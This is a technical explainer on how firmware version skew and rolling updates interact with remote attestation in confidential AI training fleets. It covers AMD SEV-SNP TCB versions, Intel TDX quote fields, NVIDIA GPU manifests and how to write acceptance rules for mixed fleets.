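# Firmware version skew and rolling updates in attested AI training fleets

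## What attestation checks, and why servers in a training fleet differ

A large AI model trains on thousands of servers that work on one calculation for weeks or months. Each server has several parts that run their own firmware, which is low-level software that starts before any operating system. These parts include the main processors, the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, the network cards and the controller that switches the machine on and off. Vendors keep releasing new firmware to fix faults and close security holes, and operators install it while the fleet keeps working. At any moment, some servers therefore run newer versions than others, which is called version skew.

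Version skew is a nuisance in most data centres, but it is a harder problem in a fleet that uses attestation, in which a machine sends a signed report of its hardware, firmware and software for someone else to check. The owner of valuable model weights may insist on attestation before sending them to hardware that another company operates. The check compares each report with a list of approved values, and every patch changes the report. A server can therefore fail if an operator patches it before the new values are added to the list, or if its old values are removed from the list before it is patched.

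### From power-on to key release

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the usual vocabulary in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that reports on itself. The verifier is the service that evaluates the report, and the relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing a key. A reference value provider, typically the manufacturer, supplies the approved values.

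When a server powers on, its main processor starts from code fixed in read-only memory. Before passing control to the bootloader, this code measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and storing the result where the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel in the same way. Because each stage makes this protected record before running the next, a malicious kernel cannot erase the record of its own loading.

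The GPUs have their own start-up process. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on each GPU chip, the component that everything above it depends on. It establishes the chip's identity from a key fused into the silicon, and secure boot lets the GPU load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Secure boot alone doesn't show which version is running, because NVIDIA also signed older versions that have flaws. Someone outside the machine still has to check the version.

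The verifier sends the server a challenge containing a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), one machine in Google's own data centres may hold several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a programmable network card. The management controller only relays the challenge to each root of trust and returns the signed answers, which are the evidence. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device, and its trustworthiness depends on every part. One network card with outdated firmware can be enough to fail a server whose other parts are all in order.

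The verifier checks that each signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificates involved. It then compares the measurements with the reference values. NVIDIA runs separate services to verify GPU evidence, supply reference values and answer queries about revoked certificates. An operator can also run its own verifier. Trustee, an open-source framework, follows the RFC 9334 roles closely, and *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) extends it.

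The last step is key release. The model weights reach the server encrypted, and a key broker sends the decryption key into the server's protected memory only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA describes this sequence for companies that deploy finished models on other people's hardware. It extends naturally to training data and saved training state, though this is an inference. The acceptance rule, which the standards call an appraisal policy, determines which results are good enough. A server can be refused because its evidence fails the verifier's policy, or because the verifier's result fails a stricter policy at the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues also list an unreachable verifier as a failure, which blocks even a server in perfect condition.

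### What has a version, and what kind

An eight-GPU server holds at least seven kinds of firmware, plus a driver that has to work with them.

| Part | What it does | Who usually issues the code |
|---|---|---|
| CPU microcode | Patchable instructions inside the main processor | Intel or AMD |
| Security processor | Guards protected memory and signs reports; on Intel machines a software module and the CPU share this work | AMD or Intel |
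| BIOS | Starts the main processor and loads the operating system | Server maker |
| Management controller (BMC) | Controls power, monitoring and updates from a distance | Server maker |
| GPU firmware (VBIOS) | Starts and configures each GPU | NVIDIA |
| NVSwitch firmware | Runs the switches that connect the GPUs to one another | NVIDIA |
| Network card firmware | Connects the server to the rest of the fleet | Card maker |
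| GPU driver | Lets the operating system use the GPUs; ordinary software, not firmware | NVIDIA |

An NVIDIA Hopper server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, each with its own copy of its firmware. NVIDIA supports only certain combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and security mode, which are listed in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. Settings matter as well as versions. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has fields for operators to record BIOS settings and the GPUs' confidential mode alongside microcode and firmware versions.

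Attestation can identify a piece of firmware by its version number, its hash or its security version number (SVN), and much of the trouble with mixed fleets comes from using the wrong one. The vendor chooses the version number, which people can look up in release notes, but it proves little unless a trustworthy component has measured or signed it. A hash is computed from the file itself, so a match shows that the server loaded exactly the approved file. A mismatch may mean that the server loaded malware or a newer release.

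Hashes are more brittle still when several measurements share one register, a small protected store inside the machine. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule by which each new measurement extends the register:

$$MR_{\text{new}} = H\big(MR_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{measured data})\big)$$

Here $MR$ is the register's value, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every item and the order in which the items arrived, so updating one early component changes it even if everything after that component stays the same. Google Cloud warns customers that this makes register values awkward to build a policy on, and suggests picking the registers that change least.

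An SVN is a counter that the vendor raises only when a release fixes a security flaw. Suppose a vendor issues releases 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5, and only 2.5 fixes a security flaw. The releases have three different hashes, but their SVNs might be 6, 6 and 7. A rule that requires the hash of 2.4 rejects the safer 2.5, while a rule that requires an SVN of at least 7 accepts 2.5 and every later release without further editing. RFC 9334 permits such rules, since it allows any sort of comparison with a reference value, and Google Cloud lists a minimum SVN among the properties a customer's policy can enforce. Intel also ties its security levels to dates, through a process called TCB recovery. However, an SVN rule can't distinguish 2.3 from 2.4 because they share the same SVN, which matters if only one of them works with the new driver.

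### Why the versions drift apart

Operators buy large fleets in batches, and each batch arrives with the firmware current at the time. Firmware can also differ between server models. Lenovo has validated two of its models for confidential computing, which means running work in hardware-protected memory. The Intel-based model uses version 1.7.0 of the firmware bundle for NVIDIA's GPU board, with a driver from the 570 series. The AMD-based model uses bundle 1.8.1 with a driver from the 580 series, and the VBIOS versions differ too. An operator who bought both models and followed Lenovo's instructions would have mixed firmware from the start.

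Repairs also make servers differ, because a replacement part arrives with whatever firmware it had when it left the depot. The operator can often reinstall the fleet's usual version, but not always. According to NVIDIA's compatibility notes, a Hopper board that has reached firmware bundle 1.8.0 can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier for confidential use. If a fleet has standardised on 1.7.1 and a spare board arrives with 1.8.1, the operator must accept two versions for a while or upgrade every other server. The brand of memory can matter too. In release notes for its GB300 rack system, NVIDIA warned that machines with Micron or Hynix modules would not boot under one BIOS version without a patch. Google handles such differences in its own data centres by generating a new attestation policy for a machine whenever its intended hardware or software changes, including when a part is swapped.

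Updates also make servers differ. Meta's June 2024 account of its training clusters gives the best public picture of the scale of updating, although Meta describes them as an ordinary fleet and does not discuss attestation. It counted more than 50 components that it updates and more than 30 maintenance operations, with thousands of disruptive tasks on AI servers every day. These figures are two and a half years old, and Meta was then planning to reach 600,000 GPUs within a year, so the current numbers may be higher.

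Many of those updates overlap. Meta's engineers considered upgrading a whole cluster in one maintenance window, but judged this workable only for smaller sites and too risky and impractical at their size. Instead, they test that versions are compatible and let each upgrade spread gradually. With five rollouts in progress, each server either has or lacks each of the five updates, which allows 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Meta's actual number should be lower, since its maintenance trains (small groups of servers that leave service in turn) apply all the applicable upgrades in one visit. It is a fairly safe inference from Meta's practice that the acceptance rule in an attested fleet has to recognise every combination the operator regards as healthy.

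### Attested training in late 2026

Attested training already works within a single server. NVIDIA (2025) listed support for eight Hopper GPUs and their four switches in one protected virtual machine, and attestation in that mode covers both the GPUs and the switches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same training jobs with protection on and off on a newer server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection made training about 10 to 13% slower in most configurations, and 24% slower in one that used 8-bit arithmetic. The situation is worse between servers, because confidential mode on that hardware blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between a network card and GPU memory, so traffic has to go through the main processor. The paper does not measure how much this detour slows training.

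NVIDIA's newest hardware enlarges the protected unit from a server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain. NVIDIA (2026) named eleven cloud providers that are adopting its confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, and Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported on 1 October that CoreWeave was offering the racks. This shows that customers can rent them, but not that anyone trains on many of them in confidential mode. In a conference talk in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA announced a multi-node solution, but they also listed unsolved problems, including gaps in the standards for attestation policies. The reference architecture that NVIDIA published the same month is for inference, which means running finished models.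 *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a research paper on auditing fine-tuning, avoids the problem by letting training run on unprotected machines and later recomputing samples of the work inside protected CPUs. None of these sources describes a training run across thousands of attested servers. Google does attest production machines at scale before they receive work, but the jobs it mentions are cloud virtual machines and photo processing.

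### One job on 2,000 servers

A hypothetical fleet has 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each, 16,000 GPUs in all, running a single training job. The job is synchronous, so in each step every server computes its share, the servers exchange results, and none starts the next step until the exchange is complete. Meta calls servers that are only slightly slow "extremely damaging" to such jobs, because all the others wait for them.

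A refused server is worse than a slow one because without the keys it cannot take part at all. If the job needs exactly 2,000 servers, the other 15,992 GPUs stand idle until the operator repairs the server, brings in a spare or reconfigures the job to run on fewer machines. Small failure rates are enough to cause this. If each server independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, the chance that all 2,000 passed would be 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. At 99.99% per server, it would be about 82%, so at least one server would still fail in nearly one start in five.

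Attestation failures caused by version skew are also correlated across servers. Google reports that most attestation failures in its data centres come from bugs in software rollouts, and a bad rollout affects every machine it has reached. An attested training fleet would probably behave the same way. If 200 of the 2,000 servers have received a new BIOS and its hash is missing from the reference values, the verifier refuses all 200 at once, and a pool of spares sized for occasional broken machines is far too small to replace them.

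## Deciding which versions must match across a job

To keep those 200 servers in the job, an operator has to decide before the rollout starts which version differences the job can tolerate. Some versions must be identical on every server. Others only have to match the parts in the same server or rack, and the rest can differ for a while.

| How far versions must match | Components | Usual result of a mismatch |
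|---|---|---|
| Across the whole job | The job container, with CUDA and the library that exchanges data between GPUs | Servers communicate unreliably or compute slightly different results |
| Within one server or rack | GPU driver, VBIOS, Fabric Manager, IMEX, NVSwitch firmware, and firmware images that ship in one package | Services don't start, GPUs lose contact with one another, or attestation fails |
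| Nowhere, for a limited time | BIOS, management controller, network card firmware and operating system kernel, compared between separate servers or racks | Faults become harder to trace |

This sorting combines Meta's practice with NVIDIA's rules for its own hardware. Applying it to attested training is an inference.

### The job container and the layers below it

Meta mainly distinguishes between the job container and everything beneath it. The container is a package that holds the training program and its libraries, including CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs. Every server in a Meta job runs the same container, and only the lower layers change gradually. Meta does this because engineers can restart a container easily, while a lower-level update may take hours to install or need a reboot.

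Meta reports that hard incompatibilities are rare outside the CUDA version. Its engineers still value consistency because it helps them debug and avoid incidents. When a job fails on a cluster with mixed versions, each difference is another possible cause to rule out.

Meta also upgraded firmware and kernels while it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports effective training time above 90%, even though this maintenance interrupted training at least once a day. It counts 47 planned interruptions in the period it analyses, some for firmware upgrades and others for operators' changes to settings or datasets. A very large job can evidently continue through such upgrades. The paper doesn't compare periods of mixed versions with periods of uniform ones, so it can't show whether mixing versions harmed training.

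GPU drivers can differ between servers in a job if they all meet the minimum version that the job's CUDA version requires. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2* release notes state that minimum for each CUDA version and say that programs built for an older CUDA keep working on later drivers. A new major version of CUDA can raise the minimum for the whole job. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists CUDA 12 as the newest major version that the 535 driver series supports without an extra compatibility package, and CUDA 13 for the 580 series. An operator who moves the container to CUDA 13 must first upgrade every server still on 535 or install that package. Support for the 535 series ended in June 2026.

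Two servers can start the same container image and still end up with different networking code, however. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. When a container starts on Alps, the system inserts the host's own CUDA driver and libfabric, a networking library. An operator who approves the container by its hash should therefore check separately what the host adds.

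### Parts that must match within a server

In a server with eight GPUs, a service called Fabric Manager joins the GPUs into one shared memory fabric through the NVSwitches. Fabric Manager checks the driver at start-up and aborts if the two are incompatible (NVIDIA, 2019, since revised for newer hardware). The minimum driver series is 525 for H100 servers and 570 for B200 and B300 servers.

A driver and Fabric Manager can both meet the minimum version and still not match. DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?* gives an example in which the log records a mismatch between driver 535.216.01 and Fabric Manager 535.230.02, although both belong to the 535 series. DigitalOcean says this commonly happens when someone updates the installed packages without restarting the machine or reloading the driver. The server then has the new driver on disk and the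 old one in memory.

Confidential mode is stricter, because NVIDIA supports only listed combinations of driver and VBIOS. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that an unlisted combination fails attestation when the verifier finds no reference values for the installed versions. The driver and the VBIOS have separate reference files, which suggests that a server could pass with two versions that are each listed, but not together. An operator would therefore do better to approve pairs than single versions.

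Some combinations don't work. With Hopper firmware bundle 1.6.0, a GPU may lose its connection to the main processor during boot in the mode that protects all eight GPUs together, and NVIDIA tells operators to use 1.7.0 instead. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one release of the 580 driver fails to initialise certain Hopper GPUs if their VBIOS is older than 96.00.68.00. Those machines need the VBIOS update before the driver update.

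The supported set can also include the host's kernel. For Blackwell GPUs in single-GPU confidential mode, NVIDIA lists a vendor's version of kernel 6.12 for Intel hosts and kernel 6.11 for AMD hosts. A fleet with both kinds of processor would need two approved kernels even if every server were up to date.

### Parts that must match within a rack

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems link 72 GPUs across a rack, so versions must match across the whole rack. A service called IMEX lets GPUs in different servers share memory, and NVIDIA tells operators to confirm that every server in the rack runs the same IMEX version. NVIDIA's *IMEX Daemon Command Service* documents a status tool that marks clashing servers "Version mismatch, communication disabled". NVIDIA's *Getting Started with IMEX* notes that IMEX also aborts at start-up if it finds an incompatible driver. An operator who updates the driver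 and IMEX on only one server therefore risks cutting it off from the rest of the rack.

Some settings must also match, such as the network port and the encryption mode. The status tool can compare them, but it returns a success code even when it finds a mismatch, so an automated script has to read the tool's text output to detect one.

Rack firmware comes in sets. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade* states that its rack systems need a coordinated upgrade of all the compute and switch shelves. Its example, bundle 1.2.2, specifies one version of the switch operating system and particular versions of the BIOS, the management controller and the CPLDs (small programmable logic chips).

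For the rack's switch trays, NVIDIA also provides a separate set of attestation reference values for each of the three update packages. The management controller's package always includes an image for the FPGA, another programmable chip, and NVIDIA says that operators must update the two together to have a valid reference. The only exception is when the old and new packages contain the same FPGA firmware, since either set of values then matches.

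The two NVSwitches on a tray share a single entry because NVIDIA expects them to run the same firmware, except for brief periods when only one has been updated. If a component keeps two copies of its firmware in separate flash memories, the reference values are written for identical copies. A tray with one new copy and one old copy would probably fail the comparison, even if it worked normally. The safest approach is to update both switches and both copies before requesting evidence from the tray.

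Between racks, NVIDIA does not require versions to match, but it publishes sets of network and server versions that it has tested together and strongly advises operators to run the latest set on every component. It issued five sets for GB300 racks between February and June 2026, during which the network card firmware went through three versions while NCCL, the library that exchanges data between GPUs, stayed at 2.29.2. This fits Meta's division well, since NCCL is usually packaged in the job container. Even the latest set can differ between server models. In June, it included firmware 40.48.1136 for the ConnectX-8 network card in GB300 racks and 40.48.1132 for the same card in B300 servers.

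### What mixed versions do to speed and results

No published experiment appears to run the same large training job on uniform and mixed firmware while keeping everything else fixed. The closest evidence comes from Alps, a fleet without attestation, where Apertus trained on up to 4,096 GPUs. Coles and colleagues found that inconsistent versions of libfabric and the plugin that connects it to NCCL made communication between servers unstable and restarts from saved training state slow or unreliable. Moving both components to a tested set of versions solved the problem.

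The size of that effect is unknown. The Alps team published training speeds on 2,048 GPUs before and after its repairs, but those repairs also included faster storage and a fix for a memory fault in the driver. The team blames the storage and the memory fault for most of the early trouble.

A job can fail even when every machine runs the same versions. One container image used for Apertus included a faulty version of NVIDIA's runtime compiler, which occasionally crashed at start-up. With thousands of GPUs starting together, at least one crash was almost certain, so nearly every large job failed to start. Waiting for a validated version can also leave known bugs in place. The newest kernel that the team had validated still contained a bug that kernel developers had patched in 2022, and it frequently crashed servers during long jobs. The engineers worked around it by altering the NVIDIA driver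 module. In an attested fleet that measures such modules, the altered module would not match any vendor's reference value, so the operator would have to approve it separately.

A small effect of version differences on speed would be hard to notice. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested GPUs at five computing centres and found that performance varied by 8% on average, and by up to 22%, among GPUs of the same model in the same cluster. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined five months of training at ByteDance and found that slow workers made 42.5% of jobs at least 10% slower. That figure covers every cause of slowness, and version differences could account for none of it or a large part.

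Even a small slowdown from an update would be worth finding. *Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting slow servers, warns that deviations of a few percent can add up across thousands of GPUs. In a synchronous job, ten updated servers that ran 3% slower could slow all 2,000 by nearly 3%. Operators could check for this by timing the same servers before and after an update, which removes differences between individual chips from the comparison.

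There is better evidence that versions affect numerical results. Computers round after each addition of decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies this order as the main factor in whether two GPU programs agree exactly. NVIDIA's maths library, cuBLAS, can change its methods between versions. NVIDIA's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, promised identical results only within one toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units. The thread is old, but it gives a good reason to use the same CUDA version across a job.

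A driver update can also change the results of an unchanged program, as Yang and colleagues point out. Some GPU programs ship without finished machine code, and the driver completes the translation when the program loads. Yang and colleagues explain this mechanism but do not measure its effect across a mixed fleet.

The evidence on firmware is much weaker. In *Is VBIOS version significant to report for reproducibility?*, a PyTorch forum user reports that machines with RTX 3090 cards produced two different training results, one for each of two families of VBIOS versions. Machines with RTX 4090 cards also had two VBIOS versions, but their results agreed. These are consumer cards, and the comparison was between different machines, so some other difference between the machines may have caused the mismatch.

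Tiny numerical differences are probably harmless in most training, since the servers process different data and then combine their results. They matter more when an engineer reruns a step to find a fault, or when an auditor recomputes part of the work, because a healthy server with a different driver version could give a different answer.

### Sixty-four states, seven or two

The way an operator installs updates determines how many combinations of firmware versions someone has to test and approve. Suppose a server has six components, each with an old version and a new one. If technicians can update them in any order, the server can be in any of 2⁶ = 64 states. If they always follow the same order, there are only seven possible states, one for each number of completed updates from zero to six. If they install all six before the server returns to work, the job runs only on servers in one of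 two states, all old or all new.

If one full test takes four hours, testing 64 states takes almost 11 days without a break, testing seven takes 28 hours, and testing two takes eight hours. The difference grows when servers in different states have to work together, or when a second release arrives before the first has reached every server.

| How technicians update | States of one server | Possible pairings of states between two servers | States of one server after a second release |
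|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 64 | 2,080 | 729 |
| Fixed order | 7 | 28 | 13 |
| All six together | 2 | 3 | 3 |

There are 13 states if each server finishes the first release before it starts the second. The pairings include two servers in the same state. Not every pairing needs its own test, because many components never interact with another server.

NVIDIA's rules reduce these numbers in practice. When two of the six components ship in one package, as the management controller and FPGA do, the 64 states fall to 32. NVIDIA also sets the order for updating a rack's switch trays, starting with the management controller package, then the CPLDs, the BIOS and the operating system. Following this order reduces the possible states for the four packages from 16 to five.

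Testing each version by itself would miss faults that depend on a combination. In *NCCL all_reduce_perf hangs with A100 SXM4 on AMD CPUs*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum reports that a communication test hung with driver 570.172.08 on a server with AMD processors, but the same driver worked on a server with Intel processors and the same GPU model. This is a single user's report, but testing only the Intel server would have missed the fault.

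Attestation makes it easy to approve untested combinations by accident. Six components with two versions each need only twelve reference values, but an acceptance rule that checks each component separately accepts all 64 possible combinations. If the operator has tested only seven of these, the rule has to list those seven as whole combinations.

Installing all six updates together keeps the list shortest, but the server stays out of service until the last update finishes, and one faulty release can delay the other five. Installing them in a fixed order lets the operator apply an early update without waiting for the rest. This works only while every server follows the order, and a spare part that arrives with newer firmware can put a server into one of the other 57 states.

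## Reading the versions that each server reports

A list of approved combinations is useful only if the verifier can tell which combination a server is running. The main processor and each GPU sign separate evidence, and some parts may sign nothing. Some version fields give the version running now, while others give the version that was running when the job started. One AMD field gives a version that the operator can deliberately understate.

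### AMD's four security versions

AMD's SEV-SNP technology protects a virtual machine, known as the guest, from the hypervisor, the host software that runs it. The chip's security processor produces the evidence. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) groups the relevant versions into a "TCB version". TCB stands for trusted computing base, which means everything that must be sound for the protection to hold. On AMD's Milan and Genoa server processors, the TCB version has four parts:

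- the security processor's boot loader
- the security processor's operating system
- the SNP firmware, which manages protected guests
- the main processor's microcode

The newer Turin generation adds a fifth part. The microcode part gives the lowest patch level on any core, so a single core that missed an update lowers the value for the whole chip.

A verifier has to compare these parts one at a time. AMD packs them into a single 64-bit number with the microcode in the highest position, so comparing the packed numbers can give the wrong answer. A server with microcode 214 and boot loader 3 has a larger packed number than one with microcode 213 and boot loader 4, even though its boot loader is older. The positions differ between Genoa and Turin, so the verifier also needs to know the processor model. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), a draft standard for reference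 values, avoids the problem by recording each byte separately.

Every report contains four TCB versions, each with a different meaning. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a set of conference slides from AMD, explains what a verifier should use each one for.

| Value | What it records | What a verifier uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware running now | Information only |
| Committed | The oldest version to which the host can return | Checking that known flaws are fixed |
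| Reported | The version behind the key that signed the report | Finding the right certificate |
| Launch | The firmware running when this guest started | Checking whether the guest ever ran on a version of concern |

Powell also gives a rule that always holds among three of them:

$$\text{reported} \le \text{committed} \le \text{current}$$

The current and committed values can differ because AMD lets an operator try out new firmware before making it permanent. When the hypervisor loads a new image on a running machine, the current value rises immediately but the committed value does not change. AMD calls the new firmware provisional until it is committed, and the hypervisor can still go back to the old image. In AMD's example, a machine boots with version 1.51.1 and provisionally loads 1.51.21. Until the hypervisor commits, the firmware rejects any further update except a return to 1.51.1.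 The commit command raises the committed value to the current one, and the hypervisor can then no longer go back.

The next table follows the SNP firmware's SVN on a hypothetical server through an update from 23 to 24.

| Event | Current | Committed | Reported | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guest starts on the old firmware | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| The hypervisor loads the new firmware | 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
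| The hypervisor commits | 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| The guest restarts | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A verifier should treat this server as version 23 until the newly loaded firmware is committed, because the host could return to version 23 right after the server passes verification.

The hypervisor can also keep the reported value low after it commits new firmware. AMD provides this setting so that an operator can install new firmware before guest owners have fetched the matching certificates. A low reported value therefore doesn't prove that a server is running old firmware.

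### A server that ran 24 and reported 23

Red Hat's bug ticket *The TCB versions did NOT match on Milan* describes a mismatch on a real machine. A tool that checks whether a host is ready for SEV-SNP failed the server because its platform and reported TCB versions differed. The SNP firmware value was 24 in the platform version and 23 in the reported version, while the other three parts matched. The same check passed on a Genoa machine.

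The server's log shows that Linux updated the firmware from 1.55.17 to 1.55.29 about four seconds into start-up. The ticket doesn't explain the mismatch, but the numbers match what AMD's rules would produce if Linux had loaded the new firmware and nobody had committed it. This server would fail an acceptance rule that required a reported value of 24, even though it was running 24.

The ticket also shows why the four parts need separate checks. It quotes the versions that AMD listed as fixing a flaw in how processors verify microcode updates. For Milan, these were an SNP value of 24 and a microcode revision ending in DB (219 in decimal). The server's microcode revision ended in D5 (213), and 213 appears in both of its TCB versions. Committing the firmware would probably have cleared the error message, but the server would still have lacked the microcode that AMD listed. AMD also notes that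 attestation can confirm this fix only after the operator updates the BIOS and reboots, so patching a running machine may give the verifier no new evidence to check.

### How the signing key backs up the version

The version number in a report can be trusted only if the firmware that produced it can be trusted. In AMD's designs before SEV-SNP, a chip used the same signing key for all firmware versions, so an attacker who extracted that key through a flaw in old firmware could claim to be running any version. SEV-SNP gives each chip a different signing key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), for each TCB version.

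Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how a chip is meant to derive these keys with a one-way hash chain. Suppose SVNs only went up to 5. The chip would start from a secret $s_5$ and hash it repeatedly:

$$s_5 \xrightarrow{H} s_4 \xrightarrow{H} s_3 \xrightarrow{H} s_2 \xrightarrow{H} s_1$$

Firmware with SVN 3 receives $s_3$. It can hash $s_3$ to get $s_2$ and $s_1$, but it can't get $s_4$, because that would require reversing the hash. Suppose AMD finds a flaw in version 3 and releases a fix with SVN 4. A patched chip gives its firmware $s_4$, and the firmware signs with a key that version 3 can't compute. An attacker who takes over version 3 and steals $s_3$ still can't sign as version 4.

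The real chain runs from 255 down to 0. The chip repeats the procedure for each layer of firmware and feeds each result into the next layer, so the final key depends on the SVN of every layer. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and TCB version. The verifier fetches the certificate that matches the chip's identifier and the reported version, then uses it to check the signature.

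A valid signature shows that the chip had the secret for the reported version or a later one, since newer firmware can always compute the older secrets in the chain. AMD wants this so that, after an update, a machine can still read secrets it stored under an older version.

The signature directly supports only the reported value. The current and committed values are inside the signed report too, but the firmware that holds the key fills them in. An attacker who had stolen the key for version 23 could sign a report with a reported value of 23 and a false committed value of 24. Powell's slides recommend the committed value for judging whether a server has its fixes. It seems safer to require the reported value to reach the minimum as well, although this is an inference from the design and not AMD's advice. Some patched servers will fail this requirement, including the one in Red Hat's ticket.

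Versioned keys also create work for a fleet, because each chip needs a new certificate whenever its reported TCB version changes. An update to 2,000 servers therefore requires at least 2,000 new certificates. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative key, the VLEK, which it derives from a secret kept for each provider instead of one inside each chip. With a VLEK, a provider needs only one certificate per TCB version.

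The host can also turn off signing. The report then contains zeros in place of a signature, and a verifier must treat the report as a failure even if its version numbers look acceptable.

### Fixes that a version number can miss

Some fixes don't raise the SVN that a verifier would expect, and others need a further step after the operator installs them. AMD's reports therefore include individual bits alongside the version numbers.

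The platform-information field had six such bits in AMD's January 2025 specification. Most of them describe settings, such as whether the memory uses error correction. Bit 5 shows that the firmware has completed a check for aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. The bit returns to zero at every reset, so a value of one means the check has been completed since the last reset.

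In August 2026, AMD pointed to the same bit for a different fix. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a flaw that an attacker can exploit only with physical access to the server, and AMD places such attacks outside the threats that SEV-SNP is meant to stop. AMD did not raise the boot loader's SVN in the Milan package that contains the fix, so a rule based only on that SVN could not distinguish a patched Milan server from an unpatched one.

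Newer reports also contain two mitigation vectors, one from when the guest started and one showing the current state. Each bit in a vector stands for one fix. For the flaw described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a verifier should check a Milan server for an SNP version number of at least 29 and for mitigation bit 4. For the EPYC 8004 series, AMD lists only an SNP version number of at least 28, so a fleet with both processors needs a separate rule for each.

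Operators can also query the mitigation bits on the host. Sampat, in *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, a Linux patch from June 2026, adds a command that returns one list of the fixes the firmware supports and another of the fixes it has verified on the machine. If a fix is only on the supported list, the operator can ask the firmware to verify it. Sampat expects the command to be most useful after a live firmware update, because it can confirm a fix without rebuilding the table that tracks who owns each page of memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs firmware sev vulnerabilities* (2026), the meaning of the bits depends on the platform and the bug, and AMD explains them in its security bulletins. Someone therefore has to read each bulletin and turn it into reference values for every processor model in the fleet.

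Installing the right firmware may be only part of a fix. AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* calls for a firmware update and an operating system update, in either order, after which the guest must shut down and start again. A training job that kept running through both updates would still be exposed, even though its server would report the correct firmware version.

### Intel's two fields

Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP is TDX. Intel software called the TDX module sits between the host and the guest and keeps them apart. Intel calls the signed evidence a quote. A quote contains arrays of security version numbers (SVNs), which a verifier compares entry by entry for the same reason that it compares AMD's parts separately.

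The quote fields TEE_TCB_SVN and TEE_TCB_SVN_2 are easy to confuse. The Linux kernel documentation page *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that the first records the TCB at the time the guest started, while the second reflects the TDX module running now. They correspond roughly to AMD's launch and current values. The two fields match until the operator replaces the module while the guest is running. The next table shows one SVN from each field on a hypothetical server whose BIOS contains a module with SVN 5.

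| Event | TEE_TCB_SVN | TEE_TCB_SVN_2 |
|---|---|---|
| The guest starts | 5 | 5 |
| The operator updates the module live to SVN 6 | 5 | 6 |
| The guest restarts | 6 | 6 |
| The whole server reboots and the guest starts again | 5 | 5 |

The last row is correct because a live update doesn't change the copy of the module stored with the BIOS. After a reboot, the server goes back to that copy unless the kernel loads the newer module again. A server could pass attestation on Monday, reboot for an unrelated repair and fail on Tuesday without anyone choosing to downgrade the module. Updating the BIOS copy as well would prevent this.

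An acceptance rule that checks only TEE_TCB_SVN keeps refusing a patched server until its guest restarts, so a live update still interrupts the training job. A rule that checks only TEE_TCB_SVN_2 accepts the server immediately, but it also accepts a guest that started under a flawed module. If the flaw could have exposed the guest's memory, someone may already have copied its keys. Updating the module doesn't make those keys safe again, so the owner would need to restart the guest and issue new ones. If the flaw could only crash the server, checking the current version is probably enough.

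Ordinary version numbers are a poor guide to whether an Intel server is fully patched. Sapphire Rapids processors run the 1.5 series of the TDX module, while the newer Granite Rapids processors need the 2.0 series, so two fully patched servers can have different module versions. Intel also publishes signed data that maps SVNs to status labels, which are easier to use in an acceptance rule.

### NVIDIA's manifests

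An NVIDIA GPU's evidence includes its driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier uses to look up the expected measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of each step.

In NVIDIA's sample values, a GPU has driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01. The verifier fetches a manifest, a signed file of reference values, for that driver and another for that VBIOS. After checking signatures and certificates, it checks that the version in each manifest matches the one from the GPU. Each measurement has a numbered position, and the verifier also checks that the two manifests don't both give a value for the same position. It compares the measurements with the reference values only after these checks.

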